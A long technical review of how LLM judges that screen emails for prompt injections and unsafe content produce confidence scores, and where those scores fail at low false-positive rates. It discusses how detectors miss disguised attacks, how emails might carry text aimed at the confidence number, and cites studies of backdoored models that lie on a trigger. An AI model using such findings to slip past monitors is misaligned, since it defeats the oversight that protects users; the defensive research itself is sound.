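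*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses two accounts of confidence from research on human decisions. In the readout account, the confidence a model states comes from the same signal that produced its answer. Such a model can't detect its own errors, because whatever led it to the wrong answer also makes its confidence high. In the evaluation account, the model separately assesses how well its answer fits the question, using partly different information, so it can state low confidence in an answer it produced with high probability.

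Almost all the evidence on this comes from questions with known answers, such as trivia and exam questions, and none comes from attack detectors.

### Where the written number comes from

Kumaran and Conmy's team changed a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes at each token) at chosen positions and measured how its confidence rating changed. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, ten phrases running from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a final colon, after which the model wrote one of the phrases. The team worked mainly with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, and repeated the main experiments on other questions and on two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small 24B.

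The line break right after the answer mattered most for the confidence rating. Adding a "high confidence" direction to the activations there raised the rating, and adding a "low confidence" direction lowered it. The same changes one token later had no effect. Transplanting activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating lowered the second rating, even though its question and answer stayed the same. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on a later request for a rating. Gemma seems to evaluate its answer as soon as it has given it, then retrieve that evaluation when prompted for a rating.

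The evaluation also contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the mean and the minimum, together explained only 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Intervening at the position where the model generates the first token of its answer didn't change the rating, which is hard to reconcile with the readout account.

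These results favor the evaluation account fairly strongly, though it may not be a complete explanation. When the researchers corrupted the answer and then restored the activations at the line break, they recovered only about 24% of the lost confidence, so other routes probably contribute. They also didn't test small changes in the prompt's wording.

Stated confidence doesn't necessarily predict correctness better than token probability does, even when it reflects a separate evaluation of the answer. On the trivia questions, Gemma's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the mean log probability of the answer's tokens.

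### Correctness, belief and commitment

If the written number is an evaluation, it may be of something other than correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it, which would show it to a user, or abstain. The rating prompt had not mentioned this choice.

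In four models that answered without reasoning, written confidence numbers separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the token probability of the option letter. The written numbers were much better at predicting whether the model would commit to an answer than whether the answer was correct, with a median AUROC difference of 0.20, compared with 0.02 for token probability. When Kumaran combined the scores to predict correctness, written confidence added almost nothing to token probability.

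An option letter resembles a judge's verdict token, so this is probably better evidence about attack detectors than the trivia results. It suggests that a low number from a judge mainly predicts that the judge would withdraw its verdict if asked again. That is somewhat useful because the models abstained more often after wrong answers, but a confidence gate needs a number that predicts whether the verdict is wrong.

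*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) separates the two meanings by asking the model two questions about each response. Belief is the model's rating of how likely the answer is to be true, and commitment is its rating of how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged. The study varied the system prompt to request a correct or an incorrect answer, delivered plainly, persuasively or with maximum certainty.

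Instructions about content mostly changed belief. On a set of ethical dilemmas, asking Qwen3-32B for a false answer instead of a correct one lowered its belief by 0.81 and its commitment by 0.54. Commitment was mostly affected by instructions about delivery. When the prompt already asked for a false but credible answer, also demanding maximum certainty raised commitment among deceptive responses from 0.44 to 0.85, while belief fell only from 0.07 to 0.05.

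Asad and colleagues averaged token confidence over the whole response. The instructions affected it differently in different models, and for two of the three main models it was worse than stated belief at identifying deceptive responses.

A prompt that asks a judge only "how confident are you?" could elicit either quantity. It seems safer to ask for the probability that the email is an attack and leave out instructions to be decisive. Wording can't fix every error, though. The same researchers tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name, appeared. For two of these models, the mean reported belief in their false answers was 0.84 and 0.87. For one of the two, belief, commitment and token confidence all separated false answers from true ones about as well as chance, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56.

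Missed attacks are probably more like these trained errors than like lies told on request. A model that lies on request generally has the right answer available and reports low belief in the false one. But a judge that passes a well-disguised injection has usually mistaken the email for ordinary mail, so it will repeat the mistake when asked what it believes.

### The same answer with a different token probability

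Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better, and some of the disagreement comes from how researchers compute the token probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets, for 20 combinations. They kept each model's answer, its stated confidence and the answer's grade fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they computed its token probability.

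| Score for the same answers | Mean score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | unchanged | 0.702 |

Stated confidence performs better than the token probability measured after the bare question but worse than the token probability measured after the original prompt. Changing the context moved the AUROC gap between the two methods by 0.189 on average, more than the gap's average size after the bare question (0.145). The ECE gap moved by 0.287, slightly less than its average size of 0.304. Under each measure, the better method clearly switched in 8 of the 20 combinations.

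Most of the change in ranking came from an instruction to give only a short answer. Without it, a model may be likely to answer in a full sentence, so "Paris" as the first word gets a low probability even when the model would have named Paris. Attack detectors mostly avoid this problem by restricting the answer to a few verdicts. When Kim and Kang had the models choose a lettered option, the AUROC gap changed by only 0.043 on average, and never enough to change which method was better. The ECE gap changed by less than 0.06 for four of the models, but by 0.34 on one question set for Qwen3.5-9B. A developer should therefore measure the token probability and set the threshold using the exact prompt the detector uses.

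Asking a model to state its confidence can also change its answer. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested models on exam questions in African languages, using one prompt that asked for a stated confidence and another for reading token probabilities. The models chose the same option under both prompts only 73% of the time. If a judge behaved like this, its two scores would refer to different verdicts for about a quarter of emails, and comparing those scores would make little sense.

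Stated confidence and token probability can differ widely even on the same questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token probability. The largest failures came when a model's token probabilities were spread out, which suggests uncertainty, but it still stated high confidence.

Written reasoning can also make the verdict token's probability uninformative, as it did for Qwen3-32B in Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports the same problem with using verdict probabilities to tell whether a judge had nearly chosen another verdict. When the verdicts were single letters, the letters the judge didn't choose had log probabilities between −24 and −30, or probabilities below one in ten billion.

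### Rewording the question and changing the answer

A useful confidence score should stay the same when only the wording of the prompt changes, and move when the meaning of the answer changes. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested both properties on nine models and four sets of factual questions.

Confidence in an individual answer could vary widely with the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o correctly named a frog from a children's television series, but its stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across seven ways of asking for a confidence score. Averaged over all models and questions, the standard deviation across wordings was 0.096 for stated confidence and 0.084 for token probability.

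That comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers reworded the request for confidence in one case and the request for an answer in the other. When they reworded only the request for an answer, the standard deviation of stated confidence fell to 0.032, well below that of token probability. Stated confidence is therefore sensitive mainly to how the prompt asks for it. This sensitivity also varies widely between models. When the researchers reworded the confidence request, the standard deviation was 0.055 for GPT-4o and 0.249 for the small model OLMo-7B.

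Stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating answers with different meanings. Xia and colleagues measured how much further apart the scores were for answers with different meanings than for answers with the same meaning. The gap was 0.194 for token probability and 0.065 for stated confidence, which is lower than the 0.091 they got from random numbers. Models often state nearly the same confidence whichever answer they are rating.

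Kim and Kang found something similar when they supplied answers for the models to rate. The models gave correct answers only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong ones, and rated the two identically in 46% of pairs. On trivia questions whose answers have several accepted spellings, using the standard spelling instead of an alternative raised confidence by 0.114, about twice the difference between correct and wrong answers.

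This doesn't refute the evaluation account, but it suggests that much of the evaluation is lost when the model writes its confidence as a number. Results from a method called P(True) support this reading. It prompts the model to say whether its answer is true, then measures the probability of the token "True". In the tests by Xia and colleagues, P(True) was the most responsive to changes in meaning, at 0.229, and had the highest AUROC for correctness, at 0.774, compared with 0.729 for the answer's own token probability and 0.629 for stated confidence. A developer with access to logits can therefore get the model's evaluation of its answer without a written number.

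### A check on automated decisions

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared how well different scores work in a confidence gate. A small model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 10,705 questions, nearly all with the answer in an accompanying passage, and got 81% right. For each score, the researchers measured the share of answers a gate could release without review while keeping the released answers at least 90% or 95% accurate.

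| Score | AUROC | ECE | Released at 90% accuracy | Released at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Typed decision model (Laya) | 0.74 | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| Same model grading its answer in a second call | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Number written with the answer | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Verbalized confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than token probability, but it stayed close to the model's overall accuracy and took only eight distinct values, so no threshold on it could select a group of answers that was 90% accurate. Rescaling that preserves the order of the scores could correct token probability's calibration error, but it could not make verbalized confidence rank the answers any better.

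The token score's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.64 when Alves and Vermeersch averaged over the whole output, including formatting and an explanation, instead of the answer alone. On six other question sets, where the model was right only 65% of the time, they could release just 1.5% of answers at 90% accuracy using token probability, even with a threshold chosen on those same answers. The experiment used one small model, and a larger one might state much better confidence scores. But it shows that a score can be good enough for one set of questions and almost useless for another.

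### From known answers to attacks

An AUROC from question answering doesn't predict an AUROC for attack detection, because the first measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, while the second measures how well a score separates attacks from harmless emails. Suppose a judge catches 95% of attacks, flags 5% of harmless emails, and always writes that it is 95% confident in its verdict. Its confidence is the same whether the verdict is right or wrong, so its AUROC for correctness is 0.5. But every email it flags gets an attack score of 0.95 and every email it passes gets 0.05, so its AUROC for attacks is 0.95, entirely because of the verdicts.

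The question-answering results are more relevant to the emails the judge has passed. Among these emails, a gate must use the confidence alone to separate missed attacks from ordinary mail, which it cannot do if the judge always writes 95%.

The gap between the two scores is probably narrower for a judge classifying emails than for a model answering trivia questions. A trivia answer can have many spellings and lengths, which affect its token probability but not whether it is right, while a verdict has only one or two fixed forms. The judge also didn't write the email, so the probability of the token "attack" is already an assessment of someone else's text, much like P(True). So the finding that token probabilities explain only 10% of the variance in stated confidence may not hold for a judge with two verdicts.

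Errors in security classification also have a different source from errors in trivia. A model usually gets a trivia question wrong because it lacks a fact, and either score can reflect uncertainty about that fact. An attacker writes an email to look harmless, and the judge's verdict and any later evaluation of that verdict both depend on that email. The evaluation could still detect something the verdict missed, but their errors may be more closely linked than in trivia. The email might also contain text intended to change the confidence number.

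The practical warnings seem likely to apply to security classifiers too, since they concern how models produce confidence scores, not the subject of the questions. Changing the confidence request can move the written score, and changing the surrounding prompt can move the token score, so a threshold needs rechecking after either change. Only tests on attacks can show which score catches more of them.

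## Which score finds more attacks at a low false positive rate?

In the most direct comparison available, *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026), a judge answering without reasoning caught 30.6% of unsafe texts at a 1% false positive rate when scored by token probability, and 10.0% when scored by verbalized confidence. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, recall fell by almost half with token probability and rose slightly with verbalized confidence, leaving the two nearly level. The study is from Apple and first appeared as a preprint in October 2025.

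The study covers harmful content, so its judges decided whether a text was safe, not whether it contained an injection. There is less evidence on injections, and most of it comes from one audit of typed decision models.

### One judge, two scores

Both scores came from QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason before it answers. The prompt asked for a verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe" and a confidence from 0 to 100. The token score was the normalized probability of "Unsafe". With reasoning on, the researchers read this probability after the model finished reasoning. To turn reasoning off, they inserted a marker that ended the reasoning before it began.

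The test used nine datasets, four of user prompts and five of model responses. The table shows recall, in percent, at a 1% false positive rate.

| Dataset | Texts | Token, no reasoning | Token, reasoning | Verbalized, no reasoning | Verbalized, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Prompts | 54.1 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 36.6 |
| ToxicChat | Prompts | 46.8 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 28.3 |
| AegisSafety | Prompts | 39.7 | 31.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
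| OpenAI Moderation | Prompts | 23.2 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 29.0 |
| XSTest | Responses | 94.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 42.3 |
| WildGuard | Responses | 21.1 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| BeaverTails | Responses | 20.0 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HarmBench | Responses | 10.6 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SafeRLHF | Responses | 7.4 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average, weighted by size | | 30.6 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 15.5 |

Without reasoning, verbalized confidence caught nothing on any of the five response sets. It did better on prompts, which are probably closer to what an attack detector reads. If the judge has to reason, for example because its operator wants an explanation for each blocked email, the choice of score matters much less. With reasoning, verbalized confidence beat token probability on three of the four prompt sets, but it beat the token probability read without reasoning only on the OpenAI Moderation data.

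The zeros probably occur because too many safe texts share the highest score, which is why OpenAI's default jailbreak judge had zero recall too. Chegini and colleagues also attribute the zeros to the small set of values the model writes.

The two scores otherwise rank the texts similarly. *Reasoning's Razor*, a preprint by Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), reports an average rank correlation between them of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it, where 1 means an identical order. On AegisSafety without reasoning, the correlation was 0.93, yet token probability caught 39.7% of the unsafe prompts and verbalized confidence caught 4.7%. The scores can correlate highly across all the texts and still differ on the few safe texts that score highest, which determine the threshold at a low false positive rate.

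The prompt may have hurt verbalized confidence somewhat. It defined the number as confidence that the verdict is correct, but one sample answer paired "Unsafe" with a confidence of 15. With only two verdicts, a model that is 15% sure a text is unsafe should answer "Safe". A model that followed the example might sometimes report how likely the text is to be an attack and sometimes how sure it is of its verdict. Top-2 verbalization would avoid this, but the study didn't test it. The study also made the direct comparison on only one model, so the threefold gap may not be typical.

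### How reasoning changes recall

The effect of reasoning on token probability has much broader support. Chegini and colleagues measured it on the same safety data with nine models: five general models, three reasoning models, and a version of Llama-3-8B that they fine-tuned to classify harmful content. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, no reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, no reasoning |
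|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3-1B | 65.8 | 54.5 | 3.6 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.7 | 80.0 | 29.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 | 78.6 | 21.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.9 | 79.4 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8 | 80.5 | 24.1 | 36.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 |
| K2-Think | 82.4 | 81.7 | 16.1 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 80.2 | 81.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 |

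Every model had higher recall without reasoning, though for two of them the difference was only about 2 points. The paper presents this as a trade-off between accuracy and recall, but on the safety data, reasoning made two models less accurate and improved the accuracy of five others by less than 3 points. For a detector of harmful content, reasoning seems to reduce recall a lot for little gain in accuracy.

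Reasoning cut the fine-tuned classifier's recall from 40.0% to 13.8%, even though its training data included written reasoning. At 1% false positives, the classifier caught nothing on HarmBench and XSTest after reasoning, compared with 21.2% and 78.2% without it, so token probabilities can fail as completely as written confidence scores. The gap was smaller at 5% false positives, where the classifier caught 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without.

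With reasoning, QwQ-32B's recall is 8.1% here but 16.8% in the comparison with verbalized confidence. Only the prompt in that comparison included a request for a confidence number. Without reasoning, recall is 31.7% here and 30.6% in that comparison.

The choice of label words mattered less. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B's recall on ToxicChat was 49.7% with labels in capitals and 54.1% with labels in lower case. With reasoning, it was 36.7% and 40.6%. The raw probabilities of the two labels added up to more than 0.99 on average, so normalizing them changed almost nothing.

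### From 9% to 99%

To see where the false alarms came from, the researchers stopped the reasoning after every token, asked for the verdict, and read its probability. In one example, a ToxicChat user made a harmless request for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools. Llama-3-8B began with a 9% probability that the request was unsafe. The probability fell to almost zero while the model restated the request, rose when the reasoning turned to what the topic might attract, and stayed near 99% once the model mentioned scams and get-rich-quick schemes. The rest of the reasoning built on that remote possibility.

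Averaged over many false alarms, the probability of "unsafe" also rose steadily as the reasoning went on. This average is limited evidence because it includes only safe texts that the judge ended up flagging, so every curve has to end above one half. The spread of all the scores is better evidence. After reasoning, the fine-tuned classifier scored most texts below 0.1 or above 0.9, including the ones it got wrong. Without reasoning, it scored more texts between 0.3 and 0.7, and a larger share of its errors fell in that range.

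Recall at a 1% false positive rate falls when harmless texts move up among the highest-scoring attacks. Pushing every score toward 0 or 1 without changing the order of the texts would not affect recall at that rate.

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 harmless emails and 100 attacks, so a 1% limit on the false positive rate allows 10 false alarms. Without reasoning, 80 harmless emails score above 0.5, but only 10 score above 0.8, along with 40 attacks. A threshold of 0.8 therefore gives a recall of 40%. With reasoning, only 50 harmless emails score above 0.5, so the judge makes fewer false alarms at that threshold. But 40 of those emails score above 0.99. Keeping false alarms to 10 requires a threshold of perhaps 0.9999, and only 14 attacks score that high, so recall falls to 14%.

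K2-Think follows this pattern on the OpenAI Moderation data, where reasoning raised its accuracy from 81.2% to 87.6% but lowered its recall at 1% false positives from 52.9% to 9.4%. On AegisSafety, however, reasoning raised its recall from 28.4% to 40.9%.

### When the reasoning has already decided

The judges in *Cherry-pick Override* decided whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient. The paper examined errors in which a judge answered "supported" or "refuted" when the case was labeled as conflicting. In one test, the open model gpt-oss-120b wrote its reasoning before its verdict. Across 279 responses, its chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In the 57 cases where it made this error, "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely tokens.

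The judge may have found signs of conflict despite giving these probabilities. In a separate test, the same model listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. It wrongly picked a side 58 times, and in 27 of those cases its own list contained evidence for the other side. Two other judges, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, got a fresh prompt asking only whether the evidence pointed both ways. They answered yes for 66% and 62% of the claims where they had wrongly picked a side, but for only 8% and 12% of those where they had picked a side correctly.

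A judge reading the supplier's email could do the same thing. Its reasoning might include a remark that one paragraph seems to be addressed to software, then conclude that the message is a routine follow-up. The next word would be "harmless" with a probability of almost exactly 1, because no other word fits that conclusion. The score wouldn't reflect the earlier doubt, so a confidence gate would pass the email.

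Written confidence didn't reveal the doubt either. A panel of three older judges in the same study reported a mean confidence of 0.90 when it wrongly picked a side and 0.93 when it picked the right one. A confidence threshold that caught most of the errors would also have rejected many correct verdicts. These results come from fact-checking, where the evidence is openly mixed. A well-disguised attack may give a judge less reason to doubt.

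Rounding makes the problem worse. Chegini and colleagues could still get some recall from token probabilities after reasoning because they kept the full scores, which ran from about −20 to 20 in log-odds. A log-odds of 20 is a probability about two billionths below 1. Software that stores probabilities to three decimals would record log-odds of 10 and 20 both as 1.000, losing the order of the emails that a strict threshold has to separate.

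Switching providers to get probabilities can also change the verdicts. In *Cherry-pick Override*, the usual provider for gpt-oss-120b didn't return probabilities, so the test used another provider with the same model name and prompt. The two providers gave the same verdict in 217 of 279 cases (78%). A developer who makes this kind of switch should retest the classifier as if it were a new detector.

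### Keeping the reasoning and some of the recall

Chegini and colleagues' best remedy was to run the judge with and without reasoning and average the two token probabilities. When reasoning gives the top-scoring inputs almost the same score, the score without reasoning decides their order. For example, if an attack and a harmless email both score 0.99 with reasoning but 0.70 and 0.20 without it, their averages are 0.845 and 0.595, so a threshold can separate them again.

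The main results for this method come from hallucination detection, where the judge decides whether an answer is faithful to a supplied document. QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives was 39.2% with reasoning, 51.8% without it, and 58.0% for the average. Reasoning is more useful on this task. On one set of questions about Covid research, it raised recall from 26.6% to 70.6%, and the average reached 79.2%.

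The gain mostly disappears on the safety data. The preprint has results for the five general models.

| Model | Recall, reasoning | Recall, no reasoning | Recall, average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

The average is never more than 1.3 points above the score without reasoning, and for two models it is lower. It requires a full reasoning run on every email, so it seems worthwhile mainly for a system that is already paying for the reasoning. (Averaging over several reasoning traces is a different method, which requires repeated sampling.)

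Changing the prompt helped less. The researchers told judges to answer "Unsafe" only if they were at least a given percentage certain. A 90% threshold raised recall with reasoning on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think, but judges still generally did better with reasoning off. The researchers also had Llama-3-8B list reasons for both verdicts before choosing one. This raised its recall on AegisSafety from 15.9% to about 21%, compared with 44.0% without reasoning, so one-sided reasoning is probably not the main cause of the lower recall.

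### A test on prompt injections

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested seven open typed decision models on 150 real injections and 150 harmless queries of similar length. The injections came from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to extract a secret from a language model or take over its instructions. Half of the harmless queries contained suspicious terms such as "password".

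For comparison, two general models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma4-8B, each produced scores in three ways: the probability of a one-token answer, written probabilities, and an answer after reasoning. The ECE in this table compares certainty with accuracy, unlike the attack-score version defined earlier.

| Detector | Recall at threshold 0.5 | Recall at 1% false positives | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
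| Tev1-0.8B (typed) | 10.7% | 22.7% | 0.909 | 0.274 |
| Laya-421M (typed) | 61.3% | 61.3% | 0.969 | 0.054 |
| d1-3B (typed) | 56.7% | 81.3% | 0.978 | 0.116 |
| Tev1-4B (typed) | 73.3% | 96.0% | 0.997 | 0.045 |
| Nimble-9B (typed) | 73.3% | 79.3% | 0.990 | 0.051 |
| Clef-Flash-9B (typed) | 82.0% | 98.7% | 0.997 | 0.036 |
| Clef-27B (typed) | 96.0% | 98.7% | 0.998 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, one token | 52.0% | 94.7% | 0.984 | 0.101 |
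| Qwen3.5-4B, written | 65.3% | 93.3% | 0.983 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning | 55.3% | 55.3% | 0.984 | 0.185 |
| Gemma4-8B, one token | 67.3% | 97.3% | 0.996 | 0.137 |
| Gemma4-8B, written | 65.3% | 65.3% | 0.965 | 0.155 |
| Gemma4-8B, reasoning | 83.3% | 87.3% | 0.973 | 0.050 |

The cleanest comparison is between Tev1-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, because Tev1-4B is a typed decision model built on Qwen3.5-4B. At the default threshold of 0.5, Tev1-4B caught 73% of attacks, and Qwen3.5-4B's one-token answer caught 52%. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, they caught 96% and 95%. The extra training mostly moved the scores closer to the right values and hardly improved how well they ranked attacks above harmless inputs. A developer with labeled examples could get nearly the same recall from an ordinary model by lowering its threshold.

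A threshold of 0.5 was already too strict for most of these detectors. At that threshold, no model with at least 3 billion parameters flagged any harmless queries, but several missed a quarter or more of the attacks. Raising the threshold to the conventional 0.7 could only have made them miss more.

Written probabilities did almost as well as one-token answers for Qwen3.5-4B but much worse for Gemma4-8B, where recall was 65% with written probabilities and 97% with one-token answers. Gemma's recall with written probabilities was the same at both thresholds, probably because so many queries shared the next lower number that including them would have pushed false positives above the 1% limit. Reasoning raised Gemma's recall at 1% false positives to 87%, which fits the finding that verbalized scores improve with reasoning. The one-token answer was still better and far faster.

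Qwen3.5-4B failed differently, by running out of tokens before giving a verdict. Delaunay allowed it 2,048 tokens of reasoning, which wasn't enough for 63 of the 300 queries, 59 of them attacks. Missing verdicts counted as harmless, so 39% of the attacks passed for that reason alone. When the model did finish, it was right 96.6% of the time. Counting missing verdicts as attacks would have raised recall from 55% to 95%, with 4 false alarms among the 150 harmless queries, or 2.7%. A higher token limit would probably help too, but it would lengthen the wait, which is already typically 29 seconds per query.

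The recall figures at 1% false positives are unreliable, because 150 harmless queries allow only one false alarm and both studies set these thresholds on their test data. Even zero false alarms in 150 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.4%. More importantly, the attacks were fixed texts that nobody revised after seeing a detector's score, as were those in Chegini and colleagues' data. Both studies also tested only open models, so neither covers a large commercial judge such as the GPT-5.5 judge that writes its probability.

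### The confidence field and the wording of questions

Delaunay also worked out what the separate "confidence" field in a typed reply contains. The models ran in Ollama, a program for running open models locally, and Ollama computes the field from the probabilities alone. Version 0.40.13 used one minus the normalized entropy, the formula that seems to fit Jev's sample reply. Version 0.40.16 uses

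confidence = (p_max − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

where p_max is the highest probability and K is the number of options. With a fixed number of options, this only rescales the top probability, so it contains no extra information about whether the answer is right. Hosted services may compute the field differently.

The change of formula could alter a confidence gate's results without anyone noticing. With two options and a top probability of 0.90, the older version returns 0.53 and the newer one returns 0.80. If the gate's threshold is 0.7, the email would go to review before the update and pass afterward, even though the model and its probabilities were the same.

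The confidence field can also mislead when software merges options. Suppose a model gives 0.40 to "harmless", 0.30 to "prompt injection" and 0.30 to "jailbreak". Merging the two attack options gives an attack score of 0.60, but the newer formula returns a confidence of 0.10, and the model's top choice is "harmless". Delaunay found that, for all seven typed models, gating on this field after merging options ranked errors worse than the merged probability did. Using the probabilities instead is safer.

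A yes-or-no question should state what counts as a yes. In a test on invented medical notes, Delaunay asked whether each patient required immediate care, intending yes only for the most severe emergencies. Most models also said yes for patients who were urgent but stable. Stating the boundary explicitly raised Tev1-4B's accuracy from 66.7% to 88.7% and cut its ECE from 0.269 to 0.070. An email prompt could similarly state that ordinary requests to the recipient don't count as attacks.

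Sending several questions in one request can also change the answers. On texts from the other benchmarks, asking two related questions together changed 15.2% of Nimble-9B's multiple-choice answers and 13.7% of Clef-27B's yes-or-no answers. The four smallest models' answers barely changed. In a follow-up test, adding an irrelevant question had little effect on any of the six models, so the changes seem to come from related content. A detector's questions about one email are all related, so separate requests are safer unless the developer has checked the exact model and software version for this effect.

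## What does agreement between repeated answers add?

If a judge answers without reasoning, the share of "attack" verdicts in repeated runs is a noisy estimate of the label-token probability, so it is useful mainly when the provider hides that probability. If the judge reasons first, a single piece of reasoning can push the verdict's probability to nearly 0 or 1, and sampling repeatedly can recover some of the lost uncertainty.

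### What the vote share estimates

Suppose a judge answers with one token, and p is the normalized probability of "attack". At a temperature of 1, each run gives "attack" with probability p, so the share of "attack" votes in n runs has an expected value of p and a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For ten runs and a p of 0.9, the standard error is 0.095, so shares of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 are all common. Reading the logits would give exactly 0.9 from one run, so a developer who can read them gains nothing by sampling.

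A judge that reasons first is different, because its verdict depends on the reasoning it happens to write. The probability of verdict y for email x is

P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) P(y | x, r),

where the sum runs over every reasoning trace r that the model could write. The token probability after one trace gives P(y | x, r) for that trace only. Repeated runs with fresh reasoning estimate the whole sum.

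For example, suppose 60% of a judge's traces on the supplier's email identify a paragraph addressed to software and end with a 0.999 probability of "attack". The other 40% classify the email as a routine follow-up and end at 0.001. The sum is 0.6 × 0.999 + 0.4 × 0.001, or about 0.60, so a confidence gate set at 0.7 would send the email to review. With a single trace, the judge would pass the email 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.999.

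If the provider returns token probabilities, a program can average the verdict's probability over the traces instead of counting verdicts. The average has the same expected value as the share of votes and never a larger variance, but the reduction in variance is tiny when every trace ends with a probability near 0 or 1.

Sampling restores this doubt only if the traces reach different conclusions, and a judge's answers often don't vary much. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a Claude Opus judge graded the same saved responses for safety five times. Its five grades agreed on 98.67% of them, so the vote share could indicate doubt about only 1.33%. Li and colleagues reran their judges twice on unmodified moderation requests and phishing emails. The general language models changed their action on 4.0–8.6% of the repeats. Jev changed its action on 1.0% of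 the moderation requests and none of the phishing emails, but it returns a probability anyway.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that some judges choosing the safer of two responses changed their verdicts even at a temperature of zero, and traced this to small numerical differences in how servers process batches of requests. Such differences can flip a verdict only when the logits of the two options are nearly equal, so a flip indicates a close call. A stable verdict could still have a probability of either 0.6 or 0.999.

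### Ten votes and a 1% limit

Ten votes can produce only eleven different scores, which is a serious problem when the threshold must flag at most 1% of harmless emails. Suppose a judge gives 97% of harmless emails an attack probability of 0.01, the other 3% a probability of 0.8, and every attack a probability of 0.9. A threshold of 0.85 on the token probability would separate the attacks from the harmless emails perfectly. Counting ten votes per email instead gives these results.

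| Votes needed to flag an email | Harmless emails flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 2.0% | 93% |
| 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 74% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.3% | 35% |

Flagging emails that get at least nine votes just exceeds the limit, so the program has to require unanimity and misses about two thirds of the attacks. With 100 votes per email, it could catch about 99% of them within the limit.

The same coarseness affects the emails a judge passes. An attack email that the judge labels "attack" with probability 0.1 gets no "attack" votes in 35% of ten-vote samples, the same score as a harmless newsletter. Ten unanimous "harmless" votes show only that the probability of an "attack" vote is probably below 0.26 (the 95% upper bound). Sampling is therefore a poor way to rank the passed emails, which include the judge's confident misses.

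Taking the majority verdict can make detection worse. If a judge recognizes an attack in 30% of its runs, one run catches it 30% of the time, the majority of three runs 22%, and the majority of nine runs 10%. Voting removes the random variation that sometimes let the judge get it right. A rule that flags any email with at least two "attack" votes out of nine would catch this attack 80% of the time, and would flag only 0.3% of harmless emails that the judge calls attacks in 1% of its runs. The vote count is more useful as a score with its own threshold than for choosing the majority verdict.

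At the speed Lan and colleagues measured for a GPT-5.5 judge, ten runs on each of 10,000 emails would take about 108 hours of model time, compared with 11 for one run each. If flagging an email requires a unanimous vote, the program can save time by stopping at the first "harmless" answer, which for ordinary mail usually comes on the first run. Confirming alarms with repeated runs therefore adds fairly little model time, but an attack that the judge misses usually gets only one run too.

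### When a model agrees with itself and is wrong

The statistics so far describe how well votes estimate the judge's own probability. They don't measure how well that probability predicts the correct answer. No published study appears to have tested how well agreement among one judge's repeated answers separates attacks from harmless inputs, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

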